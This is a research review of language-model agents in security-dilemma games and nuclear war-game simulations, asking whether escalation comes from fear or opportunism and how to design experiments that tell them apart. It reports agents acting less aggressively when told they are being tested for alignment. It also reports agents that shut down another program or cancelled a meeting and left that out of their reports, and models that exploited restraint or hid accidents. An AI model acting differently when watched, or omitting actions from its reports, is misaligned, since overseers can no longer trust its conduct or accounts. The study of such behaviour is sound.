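Letting the agents send messages cut the share of games ending in war from 65% to 42.5%. Only one agent attacked in 27 of the 34 wars with messages, compared with 25 of the 52 in the basic game. The attackers may have been exploiting agents that promised peace.

The timing makes that less likely. According to Chupilkin, a message became visible only in the round after it was sent, and 33 of the 34 wars began in the first round. The attackers in those wars had not yet read any promise, although they may have guessed that an opponent who could send messages would start peacefully.

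One-sided wars also make up a larger share of wars when attacks are rarer, because two attacks are less likely to coincide. Half of Gemini's games with messages ended in war. If its two copies chose independently, each attacked with a probability of about 29%, and most of the resulting wars would be one-sided. Across all the models, the same calculation predicts about 22 one-sided wars with messages (there were 27) and about 26 in the basic game (there were 25). Either exploitation or chance could explain the five extra one-sided wars with messages.

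It is also unclear why messages helped, since most of the wars began before any agent had read one. Perhaps the prospect of talking was enough to make a peaceful start seem worthwhile. Among the three models that went to war in the basic game, GPT-5 benefited least, even though it proposed the most elaborate plans for keeping the peace. In one game it suggested that neither side should attack without announcing it a round in advance, which would have ruled out surprise attacks.

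### Removing the temptation

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had models play several games and told them to earn as many points as possible. All eight of the newer models defected almost every time in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same in single-round dilemmas, whether or not the models reasoned at length first. A stag hunt is a better test of fear than a prisoner's dilemma, because nobody in a stag hunt gains by attacking a peaceful partner.

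Five of the models in Kundu and colleagues' study also played a stag hunt, and they usually hunted the stag. In chicken, they generally yielded about 90% of the time, which is the equilibrium for the payoffs used. This suggests that these models defect mainly because defecting gives them a higher payoff, and that the risk that the other player won't cooperate is not enough to stop them cooperating.

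Doubt about the partner still had some effect. When Kundu and colleagues told a model that the other agent made decisions very differently, the model tended to hunt the stag less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more cautious once the stated similarity fell below 80%, though it hunted the stag at least half the time in every condition. Each condition had only ten answers, so small differences may be due to chance.

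*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) found a similar contrast among 25 models. Cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas and related games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, while scores across six coordination games ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85. Two of the six were stag hunts, but the set also included matching pennies, where the players' interests are directly opposed, so the score does not measure trust alone.

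Cooperation takes more trust in larger groups. In the four-player stag hunt that language models play in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), everyone gets 10 points if all four hunt the stag. A player who hunts a hare gets 3, and one who hunts the stag without all three partners gets nothing. Hunting the stag therefore scores at least as well on average if there is at least a 30% chance that all three partners will hunt it too. If they choose independently, each must be about 67% likely to hunt the stag, whereas 30% would be enough with a single partner. Each player sends the others one word before choosing, so reassurance can affect the choice, which it could not do in the first round of Chupilkin's game.

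Results that pool different games can't show whether a model acted out of fear or greed. In GT-HarmBench, a set of 2,009 high-stakes scenarios from Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), 15 models chose the socially beneficial action 62% of the time. The scenarios include prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and chicken, so a harmful choice could reflect greed in one scenario and fear in another.

### Arms build-ups in war games

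In richer simulations, agents can build up arms and respond to one another. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and influential one that used five models, all now well out of date. Eight copies of a model each led a fictional nation for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Some games began after an invasion or a cyberattack, and others began with no incident.

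Military capacity rose for every model in every scenario. The agents could have disarmed, which would have increased their political stability and international influence in the simulation. Rivera and colleagues suspect that the models equated military strength with security.

The build-up has been described as an arms race, but a rise on all sides does not prove that the agents were reacting to one another. They would arm in the same way if their underlying model associated military leadership with buying weapons. To tell the difference, researchers could check whether an agent still arms when its neighbours disarm.

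The models' stated motives were mixed. GPT-3.5 ordered a full nuclear attack on a newly nuclear neighbour "to neutralize their nuclear threat and establish Red's dominance in the region". GPT-4-Base, which lacked the safety training the other models had received, once gave hardly any motive, writing "We have it! Let's use it."

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran part of this war game with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. They scored each nation's actions on Rivera and colleagues' scale, which subtracts points for peaceful steps and adds the most points for nuclear attacks.

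| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Less randomness in the model's choice of words | 3.33 | 48% |
| A short summary of research on escalation | Not given | 8% |
| An instruction to think about balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| An instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The research summary made little difference, even though it included a warning that adversaries may find offensive weapons threatening, which is the central idea of the security dilemma. Asking the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted reduced escalation much more. Reducing the randomness of the model's output also removed nearly half of the escalation, so many of the aggressive moves were probably not its most likely response. This is hard to reconcile with a settled fear of the neighbours.

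Escalation still grew over the 14 days under the best-performing settings. Elbaum and Panter also note that the game did not measure whether nations achieved their goals. An agent that has learned to de-escalate may just be giving way to an expansionist, which would improve the score.

The goals that designers assign to AI agents can matter more than the danger the agents face. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The players avoided war, even in a version where one side received extra nuclear weapons, which should have frightened the other. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they caution that other features of their game may explain why it was calmer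 than the nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence*.

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that a model used as a war game's referee can introduce escalation itself. The nation agents may then be reacting to a danger that no other agent created. In Rivera and colleagues' simulation, for example, GPT-3.5 wrote the daily summary of what the agents' actions had led to.

### Does a threat to survival make models more aggressive?

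Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, came closer to varying fear directly. They asked eight models to advise a state in 76 crisis scenarios, with five options ranging from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. In some versions they added a sentence saying that the state's survival was at stake and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response.

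The two added sentences raised the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use for three of the eight models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five showed no significant change. Because the two sentences always appeared together, the increase may reflect the suggestion of a nuclear strike as much as the threat to survival.

Which state the model advised made a larger difference. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of responses when advising North Korea, but in only about 10% when advising the United States. The identity of the other side may matter as well. In an informal test in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to decide whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to fire, when the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Although the danger was the same each time, the model struck in 27 of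 32 trials if the civilians were Chinese and in none if they were American.

Jensen and colleagues found that models used nuclear weapons in under 2% of responses but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the crisis prompts, so an attack in a single run is weak evidence of any motive.

The benchmark's arms-control questions are closer to a security dilemma, since a state that limits its weapons has to worry about one that does not. GLM declined to cooperate in 72% of responses and Gemini in 69%. A state might refuse because it fears being cheated or because it wants to stay ahead. When the researchers added a "none of the above" option to a sample of these questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 responses, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions. Those answers look more like caution about being cheated than a wish for superiority.

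### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a stag-hunt or arms-race test of Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 or Gemini 4. Older results may predict their behavior poorly, because a developer's models can change greatly between generations. In Affonso's games, cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

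Other kinds of tests suggest that some recent models respond little to incentives. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) gave six agents the chance to contribute toward preventing a shared loss. Most models contributed roughly their fair share even when there was no risk of a loss. Several could correctly identify which choice had the higher payoff but still contributed the same amount. Only GPT-5.6 Luna, when told that nothing but its own payoff mattered, contributed little at low risk and its fair share at high risk.

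*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) gave models the chance to keep another agent from being discontinued. Making the choice public gives a model a reason to protect its reputation, but doing so generally had little effect on Claude Fable 5.1. If a model cooperates out of habit, its good record in a safe game is weak evidence of how it would behave once it had reason to be afraid.

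Agents can also harm others without fearing them. In *ClashBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 had to start a training job on a graphics processor that another program was using. It shut the program down, started the job and reported only that training was running. Qwen3.8-Max cancelled a team's regular meeting to free a room for clients and did not mention it either. Neither agent faced a threat, but an agent guarding the program could easily take the shutdown for an attack and retaliate, so a spiral can begin with an act that was not motivated by fear.

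## Do language-model agents exploit restraint?

According to the deterrence model, an agent that looks unwilling to fight tempts others to attack it. The one-sided attacks in Chupilkin's game do not test this prediction, because nearly all of them came before either agent had shown any restraint. Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran much longer crises in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once. Nine games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn maximum, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

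In each turn, a model assessed its opponent and forecast the opponent's next move. It then chose an action and a public signal of that action, which did not have to be truthful. Both sides moved simultaneously. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender through sanctions and conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack. Payne gave each action a score from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory roughly in proportion to the gap between the two scores. A lead of five points won the game.

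### Restraint without a deadline

| Games against other models | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 won, 0 lost | 2 won, 4 lost |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 won, 4 lost | 6 won, 2 lost |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 won, 3 lost | 3 won, 5 lost |

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, three to Claude and one to Gemini. Its average action in open-ended games scored 78, about the level of a conventional assault. Claude's averaged 187, above the score for moving nuclear weapons forward.

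Claude's written reasoning shows that it noticed GPT-5.2's restraint and exploited it. In one game, it described GPT-5.2's side as "systematic bluffers" that kept doing less than they had signalled. In another, GPT-5.2 had only announced that it was considering nuclear weapons when Claude used one, writing that this was "the decisive moment to break their resolve". Claude went on to win. GPT-5.2 wrote in one game that Claude was probably "interpreting restraint as weakness", but continued to hold back.

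Payne concludes that GPT-5.2 was credible in the wrong way, because opponents trusted it not to fight. He points out that they rated its resolve "highly credible" 51% of the time, more often than any other model's. But that figure combines games with and without deadlines. Without deadlines, opponents gave it that rating 43% of the time, slightly below Claude's 46%. With deadlines, when GPT-5.2 did carry out threats, they did so 67% of the time.

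GPT-5.2 was also much less restrained in words than in actions. It made 241 conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that"), compared with Claude's 34. Its empty threats may have encouraged opponents as much as its mild actions did. None of the three models acted with restraint without also making threats, so the games can't separate the effect of mild actions from the effect of empty threats.

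GPT-5.2's territorial losses don't by themselves prove that Claude exploited its restraint. Under the scoring rule, a side that escalated took territory from any opponent that held back, whatever it believed about that opponent. If Claude was responding to weakness, it should have escalated further against GPT-5.2 than against a tougher rival. Payne compares three pairings in the same scenario, a test of alliance leadership. The most aggressive action by either side scored 850 when Claude played Gemini, 575 when Claude played GPT-5.2, and 125 when GPT-5.2 played itself. These are single games, but they suggest that GPT-5.2's restraint kept the fighting at a lower level, even though GPT-5.2 lost the territory.

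### Restraint that ran out

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all eight games with a deadline. It won six of those eight, several against opponents that had expected its earlier restraint to continue.

In two games, an agent underestimated its opponent's resolve, which is the aggressor's misperception in the deterrence model. In one, Claude held almost four of the five points it needed with one turn left before the deadline in a 12-turn standoff. It judged that GPT-5.2's "resolve may be cracking" and expected nothing worse than a demonstration explosion, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities with nuclear attack and won. In the other, Gemini judged late in the game that GPT-5.2 was bluffing and forecast an all-out conventional effort, but GPT-5.2 chose a series of battlefield nuclear strikes.

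A simulated accident then escalated those strikes into an all-out nuclear attack. Nuclear-level actions had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more aggressive, and only the side responsible learned that this was unintended. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out attacks resulted from such accidents, and Gemini was the only model to choose one deliberately.

Payne writes that GPT-5.2 weaponised its reputation for restraint, but allows that it may not have done so intentionally. A simpler explanation, found in its reasoning during a contest over minerals, is that it was behind and there was "no future turn to recover". Holding back left other options open while turns remained, but meant certain defeat on the last turn. Payne suspects that the restraint came from training on human ratings, which may reward diplomatic answers, though he can't check this without details of OpenAI's methods.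 A developer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have thought it much more peaceful than it was.

The reversal in GPT-5.2's results is based on twelve games. If deadlines had no effect on its chances of winning, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 6% of the time. Its opponents also differed: it played Claude in three of its four open-ended games but only three of its eight deadline games. The change in its use of nuclear weapons is stronger evidence than the change in its win rate.

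### Did threats make opponents back down?

The models gave way to nuclear threats less often than simple deterrence theory predicts. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level moves, a category that runs from announcements to attacks. For moves that used nuclear weapons, Payne gives a rate of 18% in the main text, but his appendix counts four cases out of 28, or 14%. Opponents de-escalated after 27% of 285 explicit conditional threats, about the same rate as for nuclear-level moves in general.

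These rates are low, but Payne does not report how often opponents de-escalated after conventional moves, so the rates don't show whether nuclear moves made opponents more cautious or bolder. A conventional rate of 10% would imply more cautious, while 40% would imply bolder.

The rules also gave opponents little reason to back down. Territory decided the winner, and nuclear damage affected the result mainly by destroying forces. A model playing only to win had no reason to prefer defeat to a nuclear exchange.

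Payne also found that credibility did not guarantee caution. Two copies of Claude rated each other highly credible, but they reached the nuclear options by the fourth turn and their game was over by the seventh. He calls this a credibility trap. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and they played all 40 turns without going beyond an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Two copies of Gemini had low credibility with each other and made their first nuclear-level move in the first turn. Each pair played only one game, each in a different scenario, so credibility can't explain much. The actions each side could credibly expect from its opponent probably mattered more.

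In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight concessions on the menu, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. A losing model might fight less hard, but the mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their positions before the crisis. This action made up 6.9% of choices.

But the instructions discouraged concessions. In the alliance scenario, Payne told the language models that backing down "will be interpreted as strategic weakness". The minerals went entirely to whoever held more territory at the deadline. To that extent, the deterrence model was one of the game's premises, so the language models' refusal to concede is weak evidence that they would refuse in a dispute without such warnings.

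### Which way does each model err?

The forecasts allow a more direct test of misperception, because Payne could compare each one with what the opponent did. He subtracted the predicted score from the actual score, so a positive average means opponents were more aggressive than the model predicted.

| Model | Average error | Expected | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
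|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +43 | Too little aggression | 59% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −6 | About the right amount | 66% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −55 | Too much aggression | 51% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 tended to make the appeaser's error, and Gemini tended to make the error that drives spirals. Claude had no clear tendency either way, but when it underestimated an opponent, it was off by an average of 172 points, compared with 135 for GPT-5.2.

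The averages are hard to interpret because the scores are unevenly spaced. Conventional military actions all score between 40 and 100, and nuclear ones between 125 and 1,000. An error of 43 points could separate military exercises from a full-scale assault, but it is less than one step among the nuclear options. A model that forecast nine moves perfectly and missed the tenth by 430 points would also have an average error of +43. GPT-5.2's figure may therefore reflect a few missed nuclear jumps more than constant optimism.

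The models also predicted different opponents. Gemini often faced GPT-5.2, whose restraint in open-ended games would make almost any forecaster look too pessimistic. GPT-5.2 often faced Claude and Gemini, which were more likely to jump to nuclear options. Some of the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini might disappear if both forecast the same moves.

### Projection, accidents and a spiral that Claude recognised

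GPT-5.2's assessments of Claude suggest one reason for its optimism. Once a crisis became nuclear, Claude often escalated further than it had signalled. GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", as if Claude could not control its own escalation. Payne calls this projection, because GPT-5.2 usually kept to its own signals and its assessments left out the possibility that an opponent might go beyond what it had signalled on purpose.

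At least some of Claude's surprises were deliberate. Payne's *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, quotes Claude reasoning that its rivals "likely expect continued restraint" and that a dramatic escalation "exploits that miscalculation". The study's figures are weaker evidence of a systematic plan than they appear. Claude exceeded its signals in 3% of low-level actions and 70% of mid-level ones, partly because Payne grouped turns by how aggressive the action turned out to be, which tends to put unexpected escalations in the higher groups.

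Jervis described leaders who mistake accidents for policy, and the models did this too. Accidental escalation occurred in 18 of the 21 games. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent showed "a consistent escalation bias". Payne attributes this to a human-like habit of explaining others' behaviour by their character. But the models had no direct way to know when an opponent's escalation was accidental, and none disclosed its own accidents, although the instructions prompted them to consider doing so. GPT-5.2 reasoned that one of its own accidents could help it, because Claude might now think it unpredictable. Hidden errors like these set off Acemoglu and Wolitzky's conflict traps.

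Claude could describe a spiral while it was in one. In one scenario, Payne warned the models that the enemy was preparing a nuclear first strike and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Playing against Gemini, Claude noted significant gaps in its intelligence about the enemy and began by returning its forces to their starting positions. In the fourth turn, it wrote that both sides "may be misreading defensive preparations as offensive first-strike positioning" and chose to de-escalate.

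Gemini responded to Claude's restraint by de-escalating too, which is what the spiral model predicts when an opponent is motivated by fear. Claude then took advantage of this by gradually escalating past Gemini, and it won.

Recognising a spiral did not always lead to restraint. In the game between two copies of Claude, one wrote that they were in "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. It wrote that backing down would show every rival that "sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". This argument closely follows the warning in the scenario that retreat would bring challenges around the world.

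### How much did the game decide?

Payne made one of the two leaders cautious but worried about looking weak, and the other unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. The cautious leader's briefing described the opponent's tolerance for risk as "dangerously high". Gemini was therefore partly following its assigned role when it wrote that its unpredictable reputation was a useful tool. GPT-5.2 also played both leaders but never used unpredictability as a strategy. Payne argues that the models' styles persisted when they changed sides. This persistence is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show how aggressive they would be with calmer leaders or without a contest for territory.

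The games about minerals, a military standoff, a feared first strike and the government's survival had deadlines, while those about alliances and shifts in power did not. So GPT-5.2 may have become aggressive because time was short, because more was at stake, or both. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate these causes.

League and Dawson suspect that the goals Payne set, rather than the models, caused the escalation. But players in League and Dawson's calmer games also wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu, which may have contributed to the difference.

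The same game might also have gone differently in another run. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, GPT-5.2 gave the same answer in all five runs for only 47% of escalation prompts. For 21%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Payne's 21 games are too few to average out that much variation. Developers have also since replaced all three models.

### When cooperation loses

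An earlier experiment shows more clearly when restraint is a disadvantage. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered small models in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, alongside ten standard strategies such as tit-for-tat. In each round, the players scored 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 5 and the cooperator scored 0. The players knew the probability p that the match would end after each round. Strategies gained or lost copies in the next phase depending on how well they scored.

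Suppose a partner cooperates until its opponent defects, then defects for the rest of the match. If p is the chance that the match ends after each round, cooperating throughout earns 3/p points on average, while defecting throughout earns 5 + (1 − p)/p. When p is 10%, cooperation earns 30 points and defection 14. When p is 75%, cooperation earns 4 and defection about 5.3. The two strategies earn the same when p is 50%.

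| Chance of ending after each round | GPT-4o mini cooperated | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | Copies of GPT-4o mini, start to end | Copies of Gemini, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 85% | 2 to 3 | 2 to 2 |
| 25% | 87% | 77% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 2 |
| 75% | 96% | 2% | 2 to 0 | 2 to 16 |

In long matches, cooperating did not hurt GPT-4o mini, which finished with more copies than Gemini. In very short matches, GPT-4o mini cooperated even more and had disappeared by the third of five phases, while Gemini grew to two thirds of the population.

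Defectors gained from GPT-4o mini's cooperation, but Gemini had not singled it out as weak. At the 75% setting, most matches ended after one round, before either player had seen the other move. Nearly all of Gemini's explanations in a coded sample mentioned how soon the match might end, but only 44 of 147 considered what kind of opponent it faced. Gemini defected against almost every opponent. An agent that does this acts as an expansionist, and its victims lose whether or not they look weak.

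The most forgiving model did not finish last. In a tournament with a 10% chance of ending, Claude 3 Haiku went back to cooperating 63% of the time after a partner exploited it, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Gemini. Each model started with four copies. Gemini finished with six, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three.

Payne sees striking parallels between the models' personalities in the two studies. The comparison works fairly well for OpenAI's cooperative models and for Gemini's readiness to attack, but badly for Claude, which was the most forgiving model in the tournaments and the most successful escalator in the open-ended nuclear crises. The two studies used different generations of Claude, so a developer's name is a poor guide to whether its next agent will exploit restraint.

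## How can an experiment tell the two failures apart?

To tell the two failures apart, researchers have to measure, separately for each type of agent, how behaviour changes when the agent's counterpart becomes firmer. Counting wars isn't enough, because the same total can have different causes. Suppose two laboratories each run 100 games and record 35 wars. In one laboratory, frightened security-seekers struck first. In the other, expansionists attacked targets that they expected to give way. Firmer targets would have led to more wars in the first laboratory and fewer in the second.

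### Crossing type with firmness

The simplest design has two factors. Researchers fix the type of the agent they are testing, and they script its counterpart to act either firmly or gently. They then compare how often the agent attacks in each of the four combinations. The results might look like this:

| Agent tested | Attacks a gentle counterpart | Attacks a firm counterpart | Effect of firmness |
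|---|---|---|---|
| Security-seeker | 10% | 40% | +30 points |
| Expansionist | 60% | 30% | −30 points |

The spiral model predicts the rise in the top row and the deterrence model predicts the fall in the bottom row, and both predictions can be right at once. A researcher who tested equal numbers of each type and pooled the results would find a 35% attack rate against both gentle and firm counterparts, and might conclude that firmness has no effect.

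Payoffs can fix an agent's type. Suppose a player earns 4 points for its best outcome and 1 for its worst, and p is the chance that the counterpart attacks. The average payoffs are then:

| | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 − 3p | 3 − p |
| Attack | 3 − p | 4 − 3p |

Switching from one game to the other swaps the two rows. A player should attack when p is above 50% in the stag hunt, and when p is below 50% in chicken. Actions are therefore strategic complements in the stag hunt and substitutes in chicken, so a firm act that raises p should push a security-seeker towards attacking and an expansionist away from it. An expansionist with prisoner's dilemma payoffs would not suit this test, because it should attack whatever its counterpart does. A flat bottom row would then not be evidence against the deterrence model.

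The firm act has to be one that either a defender or an attacker might choose. For the two network agents, it could be revoking passwords and scanning the other company's machines. If the firm counterpart only repaired its own software, a security-seeker would have nothing to fear. If it disabled one of the other company's servers, an agent that fought back would not be misreading the act. Researchers should also vary words and actions separately, which Payne did not do in the nuclear crises.

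Scripting the counterpart keeps the agent's earlier moves from confounding the comparison. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same nine-round history of a contest between two fictional nations, varied only the language of the prompt, and compared their moves in the tenth round. Researchers could use the same method but vary only whether one of the counterpart's acts is firm or gentle. This would measure a single step, and a spiral needs several, so a further experiment would have to let two live agents respond to each other.

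### Forecasts and known types

Researchers can check whether the agent has misread its counterpart by asking it, before each move, how likely the counterpart is to attack. Even a clear rise in the agent's own attacks would not prove a misreading. Suppose the counterpart is a scripted security-seeker that attacks in 5% of games, however firmly it acts beforehand. If one firm act raises the agent's average forecast from 10% to 60%, the agent has badly overestimated the danger, and in the stag hunt above it has also crossed the threshold for attacking. If the forecast stays at 10% and the agent attacks anyway, fear is a poor explanation. In chicken, researchers would look for an agent that underestimates resistance, such as one that forecasts a 20% chance of it from a counterpart that resists in 90% of games.

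Asking for a percentage also avoids the unevenly spaced action scores that made Payne's forecasts hard to interpret. But asking for a forecast may change what the agent does. Elbaum and Panter's model escalated much less when it had to write down ways to de-escalate before acting. Researchers could ask for forecasts in only half the games, or ask a copy of the agent and not show its answer to the agent playing the game.

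In some games, the researchers should tell both agents the truth about each other's type. Suppose security-seekers attack a firm counterpart in 40% of games when they are unsure of its type, and in 12% when they know it is also a security-seeker. Doubt about its type then accounts for 28 of the 40 percentage points. The remaining attacks may come from agents that believe the other is a security-seeker but still expect it to attack, or from a habit of attacking that is unrelated to fear.

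For expansionist agents, the experimenter reveals whether the counterpart will resist. If the agents attack a resolute counterpart less often once they know it will resist, they had underestimated its resolve. If the attacks continue, the agents either prefer fighting to holding back or are ignoring what they know, and a more convincing threat would not have helped.

### How many games?

Chupilkin's repeated security dilemma gives an idea of the sample needed. War broke out in 65% of the basic games and 42.5% of the games with messages. With n games in each condition, the standard error of the gap, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is

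√[(0.65 × 0.35 + 0.425 × 0.575) / n].

With 80 games per condition, the standard error is 7.7 percentage points, so the gap of 22.5 points is about three standard errors. With 20 games per condition, the standard error is 15.4 points, so the same gap is only about one and a half standard errors. Researchers usually look for a gap of at least about two standard errors. If the true rates were 65% and 42.5%, an experiment with 80 games per condition would show a gap that large about five times in six, and an experiment with 20 would show one only about three times in ten.

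Chupilkin reached 80 games per condition only by pooling four models that played 20 each. Detecting smaller effects takes far more games. Researchers would need about 385 per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 50%.

The full design has 16 conditions, which combine two types, firm or gentle counterparts, types hidden or known, and forecasts requested or not. At 80 games per condition, each model plays 1,280 games. This is feasible, since *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which had language models play a crisis over Greenland, planned 3,840 games and has records of 3,615. However, it planned only 20 games for each combination of conditions.

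Repeating one scenario is a cheap way to reach a large number, but it adds little. The models in *GENSTRAT* (2026), a test that uses newly generated games, gave the same answer to an identical prompt 88% to 97% of the time. Suppose 80 games consist of ten runs of each of eight scenarios, and answers within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5. Those games carry about as much information as

80 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 15

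independent ones. It helps to use every scenario in both a firm and a gentle version, because differences between scenarios then largely cancel out.

Repetition also can't expose a bias that a model shows every time. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times while the butcher's thumb rests on the scale. Their remedy is to compare the model with something outside it, such as other models, human players or the mathematically best strategy.

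### Three versions of a border crisis

League and Dawson's war game came close to varying an agent's type. Extra nuclear weapons made one state, Red, look more dangerous to its rival, Blue, but the players stayed at peace and even stopped the nuclear demonstrations they had staged before. Nuclear weapons were used only when Red was ordered to settle the dispute on its own terms, which made it something like an expansionist.

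These few runs suggest that Red's aims mattered more than Blue's fear. But League and Dawson never varied how firmly Blue behaved, so the game can't show whether a tougher Blue would have stopped Red or a gentler one would have tempted it further.

Researchers have at least three explanations for the escalation they have seen in such games. Payne attributes it to the models. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, writing in War on the Rocks, blame training text that contains far more about coercion than about de-escalation. League and Dawson suspect the goals designers build into the game. They propose to keep the model version and scenario fixed while varying whether the model is assigned goals or chooses its own, and whether it picks moves from a menu or describes them in its own words.

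They estimate that this would take a few hundred runs. If that means 320, each of the four conditions would have 80, enough to detect a gap like Chupilkin's but not one of ten points. The study would show whether the goals or the menu caused the escalation. To distinguish fear from opportunism, it would also need a firm Blue and a gentle Blue, which would raise the number of conditions to eight.

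### Results by type of game

Researchers have already tried another part of the design, comparing stag hunts with chicken. The revised version of *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which has 1,535 scenarios, reports separate results for each game. Each model advised both players in a single round. The table shows how often the outcome was best for the two players together.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
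|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 57% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |

Gemini 3 Flash seems to defect out of temptation rather than distrust, because it cooperated readily in the stag hunt, where cheating a cooperative partner brings no gain. DeepSeek V3.2 did badly in the stag hunt too, which is more consistent with fear. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are harder to explain, because both models cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt, even though the prisoner's dilemma adds a temptation to cheat. The wording may be responsible, since refusing to cooperate can sound prudent in a story about a stag hunt but wrong in a story about a prisoner's dilemma.

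The scores for chicken are hard to compare with the others. In that game, an outcome in which one side gives way often scores no worse than mutual restraint. An aggressor getting what it wants can therefore count as a success, even though that is exactly the outcome deterrence is meant to prevent.

In one of the benchmark's side experiments, which bears directly on that model, Cobben and colleagues gave six AI models extra text describing an exchange of messages or a binding contract between the players. This improved results across the benchmark as a whole but worsened them in chicken. Models told that the other side would swerve often drove straight on. Both sides faced this temptation at once, and mutual crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts. A fuller test would also include a message that the other side would not swerve, and would give both messages to players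 in a stag hunt.

### Personalities, textbook games and tests

An experimenter can also fix an agent's type through its instructions, but an agent that attacks after being told it is ruthless may only be following those instructions. Payne's leaders had assigned temperaments, and *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* gave the model playing Russia different instructions depending on whether Russia was to act as a spoiler. It is safer to tell the agent what it stands to gain or lose and leave out its temperament. For example, the experimenter could tell the retailer's agent that the customer records are valuable to its company, but not how far to go to get them.

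If gains and losses are stated as numbers, a model may recognise a textbook game and give the textbook answer. When Cobben and colleagues added explicit payoffs to their stories, play in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken moved towards the games' equilibria by 7.7 percentage points, and the best joint outcome became 10.6 points less common. When they gave models only the payoffs, the models made the equilibrium choice in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. Researchers can instead put the incentives into the story, then ask a separate copy of the model to rank the four outcomes. If the copy ranks them wrongly, the agent was probably not the type the researchers intended.

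Models can recognise history too. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic war games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the game. *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026) disguised real countries so that models could not rely on memorised accounts of known conflicts. Models may still recognise a familiar plot under new names, which is a reason to generate new games, as *GENSTRAT* does.

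Presenting a decision as a game gets models to answer. When *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* asked directly about launching nuclear weapons, several models refused, Claude Sonnet in particular. All nine took part when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. But a model that knows it is playing a game may also suspect that it is being tested.

In Chupilkin (2026), *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, twenty models rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in 32 scenarios. In half of the trials, one extra sentence told them that they were being tested for alignment with human values. Average willingness was 20.7 without that sentence and 7.3 with it, and every model was less willing when told about the test.

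The sentence also changed which facts influenced the answers most. The chance of success mattered most for 17 of the 20 models without the extra sentence, but for only eight with it. Civilian casualties mattered most for the other 12. The effect of a high chance of success shrank by about 30%, even after an adjustment for the narrower range of scores.

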